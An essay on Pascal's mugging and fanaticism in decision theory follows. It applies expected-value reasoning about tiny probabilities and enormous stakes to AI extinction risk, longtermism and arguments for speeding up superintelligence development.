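The rule that a government should choose the smaller expected loss applies however small the probability of disaster. If a disaster would be a billion times as bad as a needless restriction, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is enough to justify restricting a technology, and a larger disaster would justify the restriction at an even smaller chance. Most people who accept that a danger can deserve attention without being certain don't want to follow the rule that far, but it is hard to say at what probability they should stop following it.

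### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents the problem as a dialogue. (Eliezer Yudkowsky had named it two years earlier.) A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his promise. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, Pascal replies that he doubts the man has that much money.

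The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion of them, so Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

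Pascal noticed that a bigger promise is harder to believe, but he gave up this defence, his best, too early. It applies to promises of happy days as well as money. If the mugger offers ten times the wallet's contents and the chance that he delivers is 1 in 1,000, the expected return is 1 per cent of what Pascal hands over. If that chance falls at least in proportion as the promise grows, the return never rises above 1 per cent, however much the mugger offers. Pascal could also have asked why handing over the wallet was more likely to be rewarded than keeping it, since a wizard who rewards people for refusing muggers is about as likely to exist.

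These replies give us good reasons to doubt a con man's probabilities, but they don't help us decide what to do if a chance really is tiny and the prize really is enormous.

### A chain of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give a version of the problem without the con man. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. He then offers more swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance that the ticket works by 0.999.

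| Swaps accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, because ten times as much life seems well worth a slightly smaller chance of getting it. But a person who accepts all 50,000 has exchanged a certain year for almost certain death that night. There are three ways to respond:

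- Fanaticism accepts the last ticket. For any certain good, and any chance above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. (Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.)
- Timidity refuses one of the swaps. At some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in the chance of winning it.
- Non-transitivity accepts that every ticket is better than the one before, but denies that the last is better than the first.

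No theory can avoid all three. If every swap is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better, the last ticket must be better than the first. The devil can add swaps until the last ticket's chance of winning is as small as he likes, so the theory is fanatical.

Someone with intransitive preferences might pay a little for every swap and then pay again to get the original ticket back. Timidity is more attractive, and it makes sense if the value of a good has a ceiling. In Jones's example, infinite wealth would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, so people should refuse any gamble for wealth with more than a 1 in 7 chance of death.

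It is harder to defend a ceiling on the value of saving more people. If the world's total value had a ceiling, good deeds would matter less as the total approached it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could then be trivial merely because a great many good things had happened long ago in distant galaxies.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

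*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts fanaticism on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Wilkinson imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. Funding the research has a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many happy lives possible. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, and Wilkinson agrees. He would say the same of a finite number of lives, if the number were large enough.

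His most striking argument relies on the donor's uncertainty about things they can't affect. Suppose the donor rejects fanaticism and prefers to save the one life, but also cares about the total value of all lives in history and doesn't know how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough, saving one person barely raises the chance that the total exceeds any given level, and the gamble raises it more. An option with a better chance of exceeding each level is surely better, so the donor ought to prefer the gamble.

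But the donor also knows that if archaeologists discovered exactly how well those people lived, the donor would again judge the sure life at least as good as the gamble, whatever the discovery. Wilkinson considers it deeply irrational to hold a preference while knowing that any answer would overturn it. A fanatic avoids this problem by preferring the gamble all along.

The main objection is that the donor lets a real person die for what is almost certainly nothing. Wilkinson answers that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. This result is a good reason to distrust people who ignore a 1 per cent chance, but a much weaker reason to distrust those who ignore a chance of 1 in 10^100.

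He also suggests that if many people take such gambles, some will eventually pay off. At 1 in 10^100, they would have to wait a very long time. If 8 billion people each took the gamble every second for a billion years, the chance of even one success would be below 1 in 10^73. (Wilkinson thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would rescue the suggestion for anyone who agrees.)

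Fanatics also face an inconsistency. Suppose a ticket has a 1/2 chance of saving 2 people, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on without limit. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and someone who goes by expected value should prefer the ticket to saving any fixed number of people. Yet the ticket will save only a finite number, so its owner knows beforehand that, whatever the result, they will wish to exchange it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanaticism conflicts with very plausible principles of choice in games like this.

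Beckstead and Thomas also argue that people who are unsure about fanaticism will still behave like fanatics if they give it any chance of being right and handle their doubt by maximising expected utility.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, which would justify refusing Pascal's mugger. He argues that always maximising expected utility can needlessly give people a high probability of ending up poor and close to death. The idea of ignoring very small probabilities goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

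But people can divide almost any risk into pieces small enough to ignore. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries roughly an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. People who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would never have a reason to look. But someone who crossed that way once a day for 70 years would have about an 18 per cent chance of serious injury.

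A defender of the threshold can apply it to the lifelong habit instead of to each crossing. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining neighbouring outcomes before discarding any. But someone then has to choose whether to count one crossing, one lifetime or all the country's pedestrians, and the decision about the risk may depend on that choice. Barrington (2022) makes this criticism in *Deontological decision theory*, and adds that people who ignore tiny risks will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either brings back fanatical verdicts or makes people's preferences circular.

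A threshold is still useful as a warning. When a case for action depends on a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, it makes sense to ask where the number came from before multiplying it by the stakes.

### Three kinds of small probability

People who compare concern about AI to Pascal's mugging may have any of three things in mind:

- The catastrophe may be unlikely. The chance of an asteroid devastating the whole planet, for example, is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century.
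- The catastrophe may be fairly likely, but one person or project may have little effect on it, like one voter in a large election.
- The argument that there is any danger may have very little chance of being right, like the mugger's story about his powers.

Small probabilities that rest on a doubtful argument are much more like the one in Pascal's mugging than are the chances of an asteroid strike or of one vote deciding an election. Astronomers base their estimate on past impacts and searches of the sky, and a voter can use a model of how close elections tend to be. In the mugging, Pascal made his number up, and it could be wrong by a factor of a trillion. A reader commenting on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposes using the strength of the evidence as the test, so that even a 1 in a trillion chance isn't Pascalian if there is solid evidence for it.

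### One part in a million

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, and a research project would lower the risk by one part in a million, to 9.99999 per cent. The project then has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 800 lives in expectation.

Whether that is a good use of money depends on what the project costs. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that one charity's malaria nets prevented a young child's death for about $3,700. Saving 800 lives at that rate would cost about $3 million, so the project is a better buy than nets only if it costs less than that. This calculation does not count future generations.

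One can check the estimate that a project cuts a risk by one part in a million, which may sound made up, against what a whole field would achieve. If 10,000 such projects would together lower the risk from 10 to 9.9 per cent, each removes one millionth of the original risk on average. A sceptic can then ask whether the total is believable, which is easier to argue about than the effect of a single project.

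Voters face similar odds. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* cites an estimate that, in an election with N voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N. With 10 million voters, that is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. If the country has 20 million people and the better party would be worth $500 to each of them, a vote for that party has an expected value to the country of $1,000 even at the lower chance. Spending an hour at the polls for that reason isn't a case of Pascal's mugging.

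Buying insurance is less similar. A family might pay $150 a year to insure a $300,000 house against a fire that has a 1 in 3,000 chance of destroying it, although their expected loss is only $100. This shows that people take small chances of large losses seriously. But the insurer pays after every fire, while the project would prevent only one in a million of the catastrophes it targets. A government that wants something closer to insurance has to support enough projects to noticeably reduce the risk.

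### When concern about AI is Pascalian

The essay suggests a cautious limit of one in a million, above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging, because people routinely act on risks between one in a million and one in 1,000. For example, airline pilots plan before each flight for an engine failure during take-off, although engine failures cause a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights.

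Most estimates of the risk from AI are far above this limit, including the median researcher's 10 per cent. Even the 25th-percentile estimate among experts in the 2022 tournament, a 0.25 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, was 2,500 times the limit. Someone who thinks the risk is only 1 in 1,000 can work on it without falling for Pascal's wager, although the essay reports that people with this view sometimes say otherwise. At that level of risk, the project would save 8 expected lives, compared with 800 if the risk were 10 per cent, which may be a good reason to work on something else.

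A person's concern about AI is Pascalian if they think the case for catastrophe has less than a one in a million chance of being right and they support work on the risk only because the stakes are so high. Few critics claim to be that sure the case is wrong. If the risk would be 1 per cent without their reassuring argument, then by Ord and colleagues' formula they would have to be more than 99.99 per cent sure that the argument is sound to put the overall risk below one in a million.

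Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, that nobody has a sound method for estimating the risk, is more troublesome. If the project costs $1 million, it is better than malaria nets only if the risk is above about 3.4 per cent, and well-informed people disagree about whether it is. Even if the danger is real, it is Pascalian reasoning to avoid this disagreement by counting so many future generations that the project is worthwhile at almost any level of risk.

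### A millionth of a percentage point

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10^16 human lives, even if people never settled in space or ran minds on computers. A population of a billion people who each lived 100 years would reach that total in a billion years. He concluded that reducing the risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

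The arithmetic is right. A millionth of a percentage point is 1 in 100 million, and multiplying this by 10^16 lives gives 100 million lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today counted, the answer would be 80 lives, so nearly all the value comes from people who might exist later.

Häggström wrote in 2016 that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians came to see this claim as a literal guide to policy. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) illustrates where it could lead. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer, and bases his argument on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic. If buying the pint had a 1 in 10^15 chance of preventing extinction, it would be worth ten lives on Bostrom's figure. Bostrom also considered a 1 per cent chance of 10^54 conscious beings living in computer simulations. On that assumption, a 1 in 10^40 chance of preventing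 extinction would be worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

His claim about a millionth of a percentage point is less extreme, since 1 in 100 million is only ten times smaller than the lower estimate for the decisive vote. His figure of 10^16 lives is weaker. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated. He begins with cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time over a long period.

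For 10^16 people to live, humanity has to survive for 10 million centuries. If every century carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, humanity will last for about 1,000 more centuries on average, which is enough for 10^12 lives. A project that prevents extinction in this century does nothing about the risks in later ones. With a billion people in each century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is roughly:

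| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected future lives | Value of the cut, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10^16 | 100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^14 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^12 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10^10 | 100 |

In the last row, counting future generations makes little difference, because humanity probably won't last long enough to have many. People who expect great danger in every century should therefore value preventing extinction in this one much less than people who expect the danger to pass do.

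Bostrom's claim could also be read as being about the total risk over the billion years. The multiplication would then be correct, but the reduction in risk would be much harder to achieve. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the average risk would have to be below about 1 in 540,000 per century. A project lasting a few years can hardly achieve that unless it helps make the world permanently safe. Bostrom's figure is therefore reasonable only if one expects the danger to fall to almost nothing fairly soon, perhaps because a safe superintelligence would protect people from everything else.

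### Effects that nobody can predict

Many people doubt that anything they do today will reliably improve the distant future. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* calls this doubt reasonable and says it leads people to reject longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

For most actions the doubt is justified. A Roman engineer who built a bridge couldn't have known how it would affect people today. If the chance that an effect persists halves every century, all later centuries together are worth only about as much as the first, so billions of years of future would make almost no difference to what anyone should do now.

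Extinction is an exception because its main effect is easy to predict. If everyone is dead in 2100, nobody will be alive a million years later. Predicting whether a particular project makes extinction less likely is much harder. Safety research might help companies build dangerous systems sooner, and a campaign against one country's AI programme might start a race.

Suppose the project in the earlier example is 51 per cent likely to lower the risk by one part in a million, and 49 per cent likely to raise it by the same amount. Its expected benefit falls from 800 lives to 16. If it is equally likely to lower or raise the risk, its expected benefit is zero, even counting 10^16 future people, because they increase the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. We also don't know that their lives would be good.

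The burden of the project, by contrast, is certain, and it falls on people alive today. This is a strong objection to asking them for large sacrifices that would be worthwhile only if things go well for millions of years. It is a much weaker objection to a project that would be worthwhile for people already alive, because the effects that matter would come within their lifetimes.

### Small chances of enormous benefit

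People who want to build superintelligence quickly can also multiply a tiny chance by an enormous benefit. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism to cover both disasters and benefits. Suppose a company claims that launching this year instead of next has a one in a billion chance of securing 10^20 happy lives. That is 100 billion expected lives, more than the number of people alive. A critic could answer that launching this year has a one in a billion chance of losing 10^21 lives. With no evidence for either claim, whoever names the larger number wins the argument, so a government should refuse to act on either, as Pascal should have refused the mugger.

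The same applies to a ceiling on value, the view that extra happy lives eventually stop adding value. In Bostrom's 2013 estimate, most of the loss from extinction is happy lives that never begin, which is a missed benefit. Someone who applies the ceiling to a company's promise of 10^20 happy lives must also apply it to the 10^16 that a campaigner says extinction would prevent.

Suffering may be different. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that there is a limit to how bad things can get, because another year of misery seems no less bad when it follows many others. So a person could reasonably give more weight to a small chance of enormous suffering than to a small chance of enormous happiness. This would be a reason to worry about a superintelligence that kept people alive in misery, but not about one that killed them painlessly.

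More modest arguments for speed deserve a proper answer, because they don't rely on tiny probabilities and so aren't Pascalian. Suppose a company could launch a superintelligence one day earlier. If the launch has a 50 per cent chance of going well, and a successful launch has a 10 per cent chance of immediately ending nearly all of the world's 170,000 deaths a day, then launching a day earlier would save about 8,500 lives in expectation.

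However, if the hurry raised the chance of everyone dying by slightly more than one in a million, it would cause as many expected deaths as it prevented. The company and its critics therefore both have to count the 8,500 people who would die during a day's delay as well as the added risk, even if that risk is only one in a million. Whether a day's hurry adds more or less risk than that depends mostly on what the developers would have done with the extra day.
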